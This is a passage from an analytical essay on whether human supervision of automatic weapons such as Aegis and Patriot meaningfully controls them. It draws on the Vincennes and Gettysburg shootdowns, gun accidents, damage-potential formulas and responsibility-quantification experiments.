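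Keeping the key at red is also risky. Montgomery opens her paper with a fictional American destroyer on a peacetime patrol in the South China Sea, with the key off and an operator in the loop. Missiles arrive at dusk at three times the speed of sound, the crew launches its interceptors too late, and the ship is destroyed. The story isn't proof, but its numbers are plausible. A missile at about 1,000 metres per second would leave the ship in the earlier example about 11 seconds to decide after processing. An officer standing at the key with the doctrine already active could decide in that time, but a crew that first had to activate the doctrine or realise it was at war probably couldn't.

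### Limits that nobody has to watch

The strongest thing to say for doctrine statements is that they work without anyone reacting. Suppose that a captain activates Auto-Special only for the 20 minutes of an attack in a 24-hour day, and only for the quarter of the horizon from which missiles are coming. If friendly aircraft flew evenly around the clock and around the compass, those two limits would remove all but one in 288 of the opportunities for a wrongful automatic shot. In the stop-probability model, by comparison, no veto stopped more than 45% of wrongful shots until the supervisor's judgement improved. (Friendly aircraft don't spread themselves evenly, of course. A fleet under missile attack usually has its own fighters in the air.)

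But engineers could build the same 20-minute limit and the same sector into a weapon that nobody supervises. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, searches a wide area for enemy radars and destroys one when it finds it, without human approval. People still decide when and where to launch it, and it attacks only radars. Those are preset limits too, yet nobody supervises the Harpy in flight, so such limits alone can't distinguish supervised weapons from unsupervised ones.

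The best argument for a difference is that an Aegis captain can change the limits during the action. The captain can deactivate a doctrine statement, move a class of target from Auto-Special back to Auto SM, or have the key turned to red. Whoever launched the Harpy can do none of this once the drone is on its way, so the power to revise the limits does separate being on the loop from being out of it.

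Human supervision also makes the limits tighter, which I think is its more important effect. The sender of an unsupervised weapon has to guess in advance how long the mission will last and how large an area it will cover, and must set wider limits in case the guess is wrong. An Aegis captain can wait until the first missile appears to turn on automatic fire, and can turn it off when the last one is down.

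The answer has two weaknesses. First, Galluch described switching tested statements on and off in seconds. A statement rewritten in the middle of a battle would not have gone through the checks on which the whole method relies, so in practice a captain can choose among existing limits more easily than create new ones. Second, the captain has to know that something is wrong before withdrawing a statement. This takes the same judgement as a veto, but the captain has minutes rather than seconds to make it, because the captain can act at any time before the next wrong track appears.

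### The Vincennes

Having minutes to decide doesn't guarantee a good decision. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire, so whatever setting the ship was using, the shot was a human decision and not an automatic one that somebody failed to stop.

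The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. In its account *The Fog of War*, the Naval History and Heritage Command explains how the crew came to believe that it was an F-14 fighter. An operator picked up a military IFF signal from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas and matched it to the one taking off. The ship also received the airliner's civilian signal, but Iranian military aircraft were known to send both. The officer coordinating air defence had a sailor check the flight schedule, and the sailor reported no scheduled flight. The room was dark, Dubai and Bandar Abbas were in different time zones, and the flight was late. (Scharre writes instead that a real F-14 took off at about the same time and that the crew confused the two tracks.)

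Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose endorsement opens the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The aircraft was heading straight for the ship and ignored repeated radio warnings. In roughly the last half minute before the order, a watchstander reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. It was in fact climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Three others in the room supported the mistaken report, though the investigators couldn't tell whether they reached that view independently.

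The chairman thought that the altitude error probably didn't decide the matter, and that Rogers had acted reasonably given the information he had. The American military was judging its own officer, and its early public statements about the case had been wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists several errors, including the claims that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor. The chairman's endorsement is still useful evidence about Aegis itself. He wrote that the system "performed as designed" and that its sensor data were accurate. Nobody had ever claimed that it could identify a type of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgment.

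Unlike the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, the Vincennes had good information. The correct altitude and the civilian signal were in the system, but the people relaying and interpreting them misreported or misread them. The chairman recommended changes to the displays, including having the large screen directly show whether a contact was climbing or descending.

Scharre argues that more automation might have helped, since well-written doctrine should not have fired on an airliner that was following a commercial route and sending a civilian signal. That is right for a doctrine statement that tests height, speed and IFF, because the computer would have read the true height where the crew misheard it. It is much less clear for a statement that tests identity, because the crew had already labelled the track "unidentified assumed hostile", and a rule that relied on that label would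 have repeated their mistake. If the ship had followed Scharre's example and kept aircraft on Auto SM, the computer would have left the decision to the same tired crew.

The Vincennes case is good evidence against treating a human decision to fire as the safe standard for judging automatic modes. It doesn't show that automatic modes are safer, because one case in which people misread accurate data doesn't show how often the data are inaccurate.

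### The Gettysburg

Another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, had poor data when it fired on American fighters in the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024, local time. The fighters were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman after strikes in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and missiles. The Gettysburg misidentified two F/A-18s as anti-ship missiles and launched an interceptor at each. The two crew members of the first jet ejected before it was hit, and both survived. The second interceptor passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

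The Navy released that investigation in December 2025 with heavy redactions. Neither the Navy's summary nor the detailed press accounts name the Aegis setting in use, but they do describe a decision by the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes the investigators as calling his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent". That wording suggests a person in the loop, in Manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM, though it could also describe a captain who had activated Auto-Special and ordered the key to green. Until the Navy says more, nobody can fairly count the Gettysburg as a failure of on-the-loop supervision or as a success for the alternative.

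The crew was working with faulty equipment and didn't fully know it. IFF had failed intermittently for weeks, as had Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators didn't know about the IFF fault. Other problems occurred in the same few minutes. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had trouble with its own radar. People on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft were already back.

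Still, the investigators thought that the captain, given all the information available, should have decided not to shoot. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little training with the rest of the group, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. Breaking Defense adds that people up and down the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which is similar to what the Patriot Vigilance team found in the army 20 years earlier.

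Preset limits would have been a weak protection here because doctrine can only sort tracks by the data the sensors provide. A doctrine statement that spared tracks with a friendly IFF reply would not have protected any aircraft whose replies the ship couldn't read. Statements based on height and speed might have done better, but a jet landing on a carrier flies low and towards the fleet, as some missiles do.

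The case also bears on the power to withdraw permission to fire during an action. The strike group's staff got the first sign of trouble at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, when its lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the screens had shown as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, and TWZ writes that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard. All the shooting ended within about a minute. People with the authority to stop the ship had far longer than any override window before launch, but they were still working out what had happened.

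The second interceptor may be an exception. The Washington Times reports that it "deactivated before impact". The jet's crew saw the interceptor's motor burn out and the missile pass behind them and explode in the water, which would fit either an abort or a miss. If somebody on the Gettysburg did push the button that Galluch's team had demonstrated, doing so probably saved two lives.

Until then the Navy had a good record. Scharre wrote in 2018 that there had been no similar incident in the nearly 30 years since the Vincennes, and he credited constant practice and deep wariness of the system. Hawley told him that Aegis crews learn how good they are because they use the system daily at sea, while Patriot crews trained in a "sham environment". The Gettysburg had less of that practice than most. It had spent seven of the previous 45 days operating with its strike group, and had entered the Red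 Sea only on 18 December.

Even the good years, though, provide little evidence about Auto-Special. If most captains followed Galluch's habit and sailed for months with no doctrine active, the ships accumulated decades of safe operation mainly in settings where a person had to act before anything fired. That record reflects well on the Navy's restraint in using automatic mode, but it shows very little about how well a crew supervises that mode when the key stays at green.

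## What a supervisor can do after the first wrong shot

The Gettysburg fired two interceptors at friendly jets about a minute apart, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The second jet's crew had already watched the first missile explode. A cease-fire order within that minute could not have saved the first jet, but it would have prevented the second launch.

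The strongest reply to the collapse claim is that a supervisor who is too slow to prevent the first wrongful engagement may still prevent the next one, while a weapon that nobody can stop will continue. On this view, the right measure of supervision is how much harm the weapon does before someone stops it, which depends only partly on the probability of stopping any single shot.

### Damage before a halt

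In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. It depends on how destructive each shot is, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach, and how long the person takes to act. Operational risk combines this harm with the probability that the weapon fails. Scharre writes that the operator can't necessarily prevent a failure but can limit the damage.

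He illustrates the idea with four weapons that attack radars, two that exist and two hypothetical drones. He supposes that all four could use the same seeker and software, and that the software starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | What the fault could do before a person stops it |
|---|---|
| HARM, a missile fired at a known or likely radar | Hit one wrong object near the intended target, within a flight of about 4.5 minutes |
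| Harpy, a drone that searches by itself and destroys itself in its attack | Hit one wrong object anywhere in a wide area, over more than 2.5 hours |
| Reusable drone that asks for approval | Hit one wrong object, after which the controller can refuse further attacks |
| Reusable drone that doesn't ask | Hit wrong objects until it runs out of missiles, perhaps over 8 to 24 hours |

A supervised weapon falls between the last two rows. It doesn't wait for approval, so the fault can repeat, but a supervisor can stop it before it runs out of ammunition.

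The U.S. Department of Defense directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, and explicitly excludes reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing.

A simple formula gives a rough upper limit on the harm:

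wrongful shots before a halt ≈ firing rate × time to halt

The time to halt runs from the first wrongful shot until the weapon stops. It includes realising something is wrong, deciding what to do, reaching the control and waiting for the system to respond. The ammunition loaded also limits the number of shots.

Suppose a system carries 24 missiles and keeps mistaking friendly aircraft for enemy missiles, firing at one every 4 seconds. The supervisor's halt takes effect 20 seconds after the first launch. By then the system has launched five missiles, at 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. If nobody could stop it, it would launch all 24, the last after 92 seconds.

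| Time to halt | Missiles launched | Missiles held back |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 2 | 22 |
| 20 s | 5 | 19 |
| 60 s | 15 | 9 |
| 5 min | 24 | 0 |

If the supervisor can also abort missiles in flight, and each takes 10 seconds to arrive, halting at 20 seconds saves two more aircraft. Three missiles have struck by then, but the two launched at 12 and 16 seconds are still in the air.

A designer can also use the formula to work out how quickly a supervisor must act to keep wrongful launches within a limit. If the department decided that more than two would be unacceptable, this system's supervisor would have to stop it within 8 seconds. The directive sets no such limit, so it doesn't settle whether stopping the system after five launches is good enough.

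### How long a halt really takes

The 20 seconds in the example may be optimistic. Supervisors get a new chance to object at each launch, which seems to help a lot. In the earlier model, a supervisor with a 5-second window stops 36% of wrongful shots. With five independent chances, the supervisor would miss all five only about 11% of the time.

A supervisor's chances of catching each wrong shot aren't independent. Someone who mistook the first friendly aircraft for a missile will probably mistake the next one too, because the display shows both aircraft the same way. But a wrong shot often produces information from outside the system that the supervisor didn't have before, such as a pilot's radio call or another ship's report of a missing aircraft. That information can change the supervisor's mind.

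The news then has to reach somebody who can act on it. *Five minutes of chaos* quotes investigators who found that, on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. In the example, an order that late would save nothing.

Errors rarely come every 4 seconds, because a friendly aircraft has to appear and look hostile each time. Scharre's example of a successful halt is Patriot in 2003, when people withdrew the system's permission to fire after two shootdowns more than a week apart. When errors are that far apart, a halt that takes hours can still prevent the next one.

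But a halt that slow doesn't require anyone on the loop. Scharre points out that people who launch Harpy drones can stop launching them once they learn of a mistake, even if they can't recall those already in the air. Supervision adds the power to stop a weapon mid-mission, which prevents the shots it would otherwise have fired before running out of ammunition or finishing its mission. If the weapon carries a single warhead, there are no further shots to prevent, so a supervisor who can't stop the first attack adds nothing to its safety.

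### Where the reply fails

The example depends on the gap between launches. If the same system fired its 24 missiles half a second apart, the last would leave after 11.5 seconds, and a halt at 20 seconds would stop none of them. Saturation attacks are the best reason to use automatic mode, but they are also when a system most needs to fire quickly. Scharre compares supervision to the steering wheel of a self-driving car. In dense traffic at highway speed, an inattentive driver who can grab the wheel has "merely the illusion of control", but in a slow car with an attentive driver, the brake may be a real safeguard.

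The formula also counts shots, not deaths. If the first interceptor hits an airliner with 290 people aboard, the number killed on Iran Air Flight 655, preventing 19 more launches is still worth a great deal, but the supervisor has failed to prevent a catastrophe. In a crisis, a single shot at the wrong country's aircraft could do comparable damage even if it killed only one pilot.

A supervisor who doesn't recognise the first shot as a mistake has no reason to halt the system, so the time to halt has no upper limit. A wrongful interception can look like a successful one on the screen, since in both cases the system reports a hostile track that then disappears. Scharre notes that Patriot had no way to detect that it had shot down a friendly aircraft.

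The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979 is a civilian parallel. Several automatic safeguards and the operators reacted within 13 seconds. But the operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. One indicator had failed and a repair tag covered the other. The operators had full authority over the plant but didn't know what to correct.

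Lost communications can turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one. Scharre distinguishes three ways to design an uncrewed vehicle for this situation. A fail-safe vehicle can attack only targets that people have already approved, a fail-dangerous one can also defend itself with limited force, and a fail-deadly one can go on selecting new targets by itself. Losing the link stops a fail-safe vehicle from starting any new automatic engagement, as a supervisor would otherwise have to do. Only the ammunition, the fuel or the end of the mission limits the harm from a fail-deadly vehicle.

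With the fail-safe design, an enemy who can jam the link can also disarm the weapon. Most existing supervised defences avoid this problem because their crews sit in the same ship, base or vehicle as the weapon. Their controls don't rely on a radio link, and the crew, unlike the supervisors of a distant drone, can physically disable the weapon if the software stops responding.

Identical weapons can fail together. Ten batteries running the same faulty software would launch 50 missiles if each supervisor halted the fire after 20 seconds, and 240 if nobody could stop them. Scharre argues that people provide some protection here because they err in different ways, and thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. That is a good argument for having many supervisors who think for themselves. It is weaker for crews trained to trust the machine, as Patriot's were, because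 that training can lead them all to make the same mistake.

Being able to halt the system after a wrong shot helps least when an enemy's automatic weapons fire back. Halting one's own system doesn't halt theirs, and a supervisor under return fire has a strong reason to leave automatic mode on. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. Analysts disagreed about what started it, but automated trading at least made it worse. Regulators responded with measures including circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre points out that nobody has the authority to pause a war this way.

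Some advocates of a ban share part of his analysis. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* accepts that the danger of fratricide at machine speed gives armed forces a reason to keep people as a fail-safe. It also warns that small or stealthy autonomous weapons could make disarming surprise attacks easier. A supervisor's power to halt the weapons does not address that danger, because it comes from weapons working as intended.

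### What happened in real accidents

The deadliest of the documented gun accidents happened on 12 October 2007 at Lohatla, an army training ground in South Africa. Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft guns, lined up 20 metres apart, were firing at ground targets. The defence minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), describes how technicians repaired a stoppage on the gun at the right-hand end. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left and fired a burst of 15 to 20 shots down the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

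Nobody could have stopped that burst once it began, because even the longest estimate, roughly two seconds, is too short for a person to see the gun turn, understand the danger and reach a control. Accounts of its length conflict. Lekota's statement puts it at under a second, and *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) reports that he told parliament it lasted one-eighth of a second. That can't be right if the gun fired about 550 rounds a minute, the rate given in *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), because 15 to 20 rounds would then take roughly two seconds. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports eight shells in two seconds.

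Hosken and colleagues gave a very different account the day after the accident, in which the gun emptied two 250-round magazines while an officer tried and failed to shut it down. Emptying them would have taken nearly a minute at 550 rounds a minute. If that were true, the officer at Lohatla would have had time to intervene but no working control. The minister's account contradicts this one and is more credible, because it came after the first confusion and the later inquiry found nothing to support the earlier one.

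Lohatla isn't a case of failed on-the-loop supervision either. The crews had set the guns to manual, aiming each one and clamping its barrel in place, so no computer was choosing targets. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that a board of inquiry blamed the mechanism that connects a selector lever to the gearbox that turns the gun. Engelbrecht reports that the inquiries also ruled out software and negligence. He quotes a defence IT specialist, Richard Young, who still thought there had been negligence because the guns seemed to lack physical stops, which keep a gun from turning too far without anyone having to react.

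The power to halt later harm did matter after the accident. The army suspended firing of all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns, according to a reply published by People's Assembly. The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of that type, so the suspension may well have prevented a second accident. But the order came from army headquarters and would have worked equally well for an unsupervised weapon. The board also learned that a pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer hadn't told South Africa, so nobody there knew to act on the earlier failure.

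In February 1991, off Kuwait, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, metal strips that confuse an enemy's radar. The nearby frigate USS Jarrett carried a Phalanx, an American naval gun, that "had already been set to auto-engage", according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and some rounds hit the Missouri. Wikiwand's *USS Jarrett* reports that four rounds from a single burst hit the ship and that no one was injured.

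The two accounts disagree about whether a real missile was approaching. Wikiwand places the accident before dawn, during an Iraqi missile attack, while The War Zone places it that afternoon, after a British ship mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a launch. Neither mentions anyone stopping the gun or says how long it fired. The early Phalanx fired up to 50 rounds a second, and at that rate four rounds take less than a tenth of a second. A supervisor might have prevented a second burst, but could not realistically have kept those four rounds from hitting the Missouri once the gun started firing.

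People chose the target in the other well-documented Phalanx accident. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* describes a June 1996 exercise in which an American A-6E jet towed a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri to shoot at. The destroyer's crew locked the gun onto the jet instead. Its engines quickly caught fire, and both airmen ejected and survived. Investigators first suspected the gun but later blamed human error.

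The crew probably had more time to avoid the mistake than to correct it. American officials said that the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, or more than 20 seconds at 340 knots, while a Japanese official said that the towline was only 100 metres long, or about half a second. There is no record of how long the crew took to stop the gun. Since the jet was the only aircraft in danger, stopping the gun could have saved it only in the first moments of fire. Even less is known about an accident in October 1989, when rounds or fragments from the Phalanx on the USS El Paso killed an officer aboard the USS Iwo Jima during a gunnery exercise. Early news reports did not make clear which mode the gun was in or how long the burst lasted.

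These cases support the critics' view of guns, because the harm came in the first burst. They are much less informative about missiles, which are launched seconds or minutes apart, as the Gettysburg's were. Accidents are also a biased sample, because newspapers may not report a case where a supervisor stops a weapon after one harmless burst. The lack of successful halts in these accounts is therefore weak evidence that they never happen.

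### The first person killed

Critics can accept this calculation and still object that no person judged whether any of the five aircraft hit in the example should be a target. Preventing the other 19 launches is valuable, but it doesn't give anyone control over the decision to kill the people in the first aircraft. That decision matters to those who want a ban. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) record that "meaningful human control" became a major theme of United Nations talks in 2014 and that many supporters of a ban wanted to require it.

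Scharre's own analysis gives this objection some support. He separates three roles people play in attacks: the essential operator makes the weapon work, the moral agent judges whether force is appropriate against this target, and the fail-safe steps in when something goes wrong. A supervisor who halts a run of wrongful shots acts as a fail-safe, but nobody acted as a moral agent for the first target, except in the general sense that somebody had judged the weapon fit to use there.

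He illustrates all three roles with an American F-15E crew over Serbia in 1999, who were steering a bomb towards a suspected radar using the picture from its camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The crew had only seconds, about as long as many override windows, but they could see the target and were already controlling the bomb. They protected the first potential victims, which a supervisor who can only halt later shots cannot do.

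One answer from defenders is that the human decision comes earlier, when a commander activates the weapon at a place and time where missiles are the expected targets. Scharre holds that the person who employs an autonomous weapon remains responsible for ensuring beforehand that its use is lawful. But he concedes that this person judges an attack on a kind of target across an area, and is less able to account for the circumstances of each target. Commanders can also use this form of control, like preset limits, with unsupervised weapons.

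The other answer is that the collapse claim equates supervised weapons with unsupervised ones, so defenders can refute it by showing only that a supervisor sometimes improves the outcome. The damage argument shows this for any weapon that fires its shots far enough apart and has a supervisor who learns of a mistake before the ammunition runs out. It doesn't show that anyone controlled the first shot, and Scharre doesn't claim that it does. His paper is about safety and deliberately leaves aside what would make human control meaningful in a moral or legal sense.

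Defenders may add that a ship's crew could die if the system waited for approval. That danger can justify accepting the risk to the first aircraft, but it doesn't mean that anyone decided to fire on that aircraft.

The critics' objection becomes weaker with each shot after the first. Once a supervisor has good reason to think the weapon is attacking friendly aircraft, leaving it in automatic mode is a human decision that affects the next people it might attack. An inquiry can examine that decision separately from the first mistake, as the Navy's did when it recorded that the Gettysburg strike group went five minutes without an order to cease fire.

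## How to measure what the supervisor contributes

Accident reports record the wrongful shots that a supervisor failed to stop, but seldom those a supervisor prevented, and they can't show what the same weapon would have done with nobody watching. Testing the collapse claim requires comparing the weapon's results with and without a supervisor, which should be the same if on-the-loop supervision amounts to no control.

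### Counting with and without a supervisor

Suppose a system in automatic mode would carry out 1,000 engagements if no one intervened, 20 (2%) of them against friendly aircraft and 980 against real threats. The supervisor has a stop probability of 36%, the stop-probability model's figure for a 5-second window, and mistakenly vetoes 1% of the engagements against real threats.

| Supervisor | Vetoes | Friendly aircraft spared, of 20 | Real threats let through, of 980 |
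|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops 36% of wrongful shots, vetoes 1% of correct ones | 17 | about 7 | about 10 |
| Never vetoes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetoes 17 engagements at random | 17 | 0.3 on average | 16.7 on average |

A supervisor who never vetoes produces the same result as no supervisor. The collapse claim depends on this case, which makes it demanding, since even a stop probability of 5% would spare one aircraft in this example.

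Whether sparing seven aircraft is worth letting ten threats through depends on how much harm a lost aircraft and a missed threat would each do. The supervisor lets through about 1.4 threats for each aircraft spared, though a second interceptor or a gun may still engage a threat after a veto. This ratio depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. If only 0.2% of its engagements were against friendly aircraft, the same supervisor would let through about 14 threats for each aircraft spared. At the rate of Patriot's American units in 2003, two wrongful engagements in 11, the supervisor would spare about 65 aircraft in 1,000 engagements and let through eight threats.

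The veto rate alone doesn't show how much a supervisor contributes. A low rate may mean that the machine made no mistakes, and a high rate can come from vetoing at random. The random supervisor in the table vetoes as often as the competent one but saves almost nobody. To interpret the number of vetoes, an investigator has to know how many of the intended engagements were wrong.

### A person's share in the outcome

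Douer and Meyer (2018), engineers at Tel Aviv University, offer a different measure in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. By responsibility they mean causal responsibility, the person's own contribution to what the combined system does, not their duty or blame. They measure it with entropy, information theory's standard measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0.

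For a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, the person's share is

share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is whether the weapon engages an object, and Y is how the machine classified it. H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone knows the classification, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The supervisor's share is H(Z | Y) / H(Z). It is 0 if the supervisor always goes along with the machine, because the classification then determines whether the weapon engages. It is 1 if the supervisor's decisions have no connection with the classification.

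The formula requires data on the objects that the machine passed over as well as those it selected for attack. Suppose that the 1,000 objects selected in the example came from 10,000 tracked objects, and that the supervisor left the other 9,000 alone. The weapon engages 983 objects, which gives H(Z) = 0.464 bits. Once the classification is known, the only uncertainty left is which of the 1,000 the supervisor will veto. That uncertainty is 0.124 bits for each of the 1,000, or 0.0124 bits averaged over all 10,000. The supervisor's share is 0.0124/0.464, a little under 3%.

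This supervisor saved more than a third of the friendly aircraft, but their share is just under 3% because the formula averages over every object and vetoes are rare. A supervisor who vetoed 17 engagements at random would get about the same share, so it measures how much the person influences the system, not whether that influence helps. A low share is therefore weak support for the claim that on-the-loop supervision collapses into having no human in control. That claim is better judged by the number of aircraft spared and threats let through.

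Douer and Meyer's example is an autonomous weapon in surroundings where 20% of the objects are targets. The model's inputs are how common targets are, how well the person and the machine can each distinguish targets from other objects, and how much weight each gives to hitting a non-target versus missing a target. If the machine is more than twice as good at distinguishing targets, the person's share falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. If the two are equally good, the share is 40–60% when both are accurate and 60–80% when both are poor, because a poor machine gives the person little useful information. The share also rises when the two weigh errors very differently. A person who minds hitting a civilian far more than the designers did has reason to rely less on the machine, even a very accurate one.

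These results depend on the strong assumptions that the person is rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and observes something about the object that is independent of what the machine observes. A supervisor looking at symbols from the weapon's own radar has no such independent view, so the model probably overstates what that supervisor could add. The model also assumes stable conditions and leaves out time, so, as Douer and Meyer point out, it can give the same share for a person in the loop and a person on the loop. It therefore can't test the critics' main argument, which is about time.

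### Judging a single event

An average share does little to help a board of inquiry explain a single shootdown. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two further measures for single events. One compares how much the person's own observation and the machine's report each contributed to what the person should have believed. The other assesses how reasonable the person's action was, given everything known at the time.

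In their worked example, 20% of objects are signals. The machine flags 69% of signals and 7% of everything else, and it has flagged this object. Based on that flag alone, the chance that the object is a signal is 72%. Based on the person's own observation alone, it is 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. The person's share in forming that belief is 79%, even though the machine is generally better at telling signals from other objects. The person rejects the object, which turns out to be a signal. The decision still gets the top score for reasonableness, because someone who decides this way should expect to be wrong 8% of the time.

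The military equivalent is a supervisor who vetoes an engagement on good evidence that the track is an airliner, and so lets through what turns out to be a missile. A board that used these measures would have to judge the veto on the evidence available at the time, which would give some protection against hindsight.

The measures are much less helpful when a supervisor did nothing. Douer and Meyer assign the person a share of zero when the system decided and acted alone, as when a car brakes in an emergency without the driver. Yet in their earlier weapon model, a supervisor's silence counts as a decision to let the engagement go ahead. Critics and defenders of automatic mode disagree about which description fits a silent supervisor, and the mathematics can't settle the question.

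### What people did in the experiments

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested how well the model predicts behaviour. Sixty students played quality inspectors who judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed a machine's classification of the item. For half of the students, the heights of defective and sound items overlapped so much that judging by eye was hard. Each student did 100 trials with a poor machine and 100 with a good one, and the first 50 trials with each machine were practice.

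| Student's own ability | Machine | Share predicted by the model | Share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted well except when students who were poor judges worked with a good machine. These students overestimated their own ability and overruled the machine too often. They distinguished defective items from sound ones less accurately than the machine would have alone, so comparing results with and without them would have counted their contribution as negative. A second experiment with 30 students repeated the result. The model again predicted a share of 12%, but the measured share was 43%.

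*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) shows the size of the loss in an experiment where 30 students did the task while 30 others watched. With the good machine, the students who did the task caught about 78% of the defective items and threw away about 17% of the sound ones. If they had always obeyed the light, they would have caught 87% and thrown away 13%.

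In the 2019 experiments, students' sense of their own responsibility correlated strongly with their measured share across six conditions, though six averages are not many. How good the machine seemed affected this sense more than what the student had actually contributed. On a seven-point scale, the poor judges rated their own contribution 4.3 with the poor machine and 2.5 with the good one.

These findings apply only in part to weapon crews. The students interfered too much, whereas Patriot crews were trained to trust the system without question. The inspectors also saw defects in 40% of items, had no attack to fear, and learned after every trial whether they had been right, which a weapon supervisor may not learn in a whole career.

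### A test for weapon crews

A drill can come much closer than combat to supplying the missing data, because in combat wrongful engagements are rare and nobody can fight the same battle again without the crew. Instructors would feed simulated attacks to a real console during ordinary watches and include some friendly aircraft that the software mistakes for missiles. These mistakes should resemble errors the system has made before, and the crew shouldn't know when to expect them. Engineers would then run the same attacks through the same software with nobody at the console. The supervisor's contribution is the difference between the two runs in friendly aircraft hit and threats let through.

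The test would have to be fairly large. Estimating a stop probability near 36% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 90 inserted friendly aircraft. Estimating a mistaken-veto rate near 1% to within half a point takes about 1,500 real threats. Thirty crews would be enough if each faced three friendly aircraft and 50 threats, though differences between crews would widen the margins. Nearly 6% of the engagements would then be wrongful, which may be far more than in service, and crews that meet many false tracks learn to look for them. Showing each crew fewer friendly aircraft would be more realistic but would require more crews.

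A single comparison with and without a supervisor would measure the combined effect of all the supervisor's powers. To separate them, some crews could have only the veto, while others could only halt fire or change the mode. Another group could face the same attacks in semi-automatic mode, which would show whether requiring approval gives better results. The run without a supervisor should use the preset limits a commander would choose for an unwatched weapon, since they would probably differ from those for a watched one.

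Some of the methods needed already exist. Aegis crews run their doctrine against live traffic with the weapons disabled, and evaluators counted simulated fratricides when the army tested new Patriot software in 2006. Running the same scenarios again without the crews would have shown how many fratricides the crews had prevented or caused. Because no drill can reproduce the fear of a real attack, the results would be more useful for comparing modes and training methods than for predicting losses in war.

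### The moral crumple zone

A supervisor who has little effect on the outcome may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation that built or bought it.

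Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, describe a small example from an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts a cleaning cycle, which ruins any milk still inside. These alerts are correct 99.975% of the time. Even an operator who suspects a false alert should obey it, because the tank is still 99.8% likely to be empty and a needless check costs 750 shekels, while a spoiled tank costs about 5,000. Since the best policy is always to obey, the operator's calculated share of responsibility is zero.

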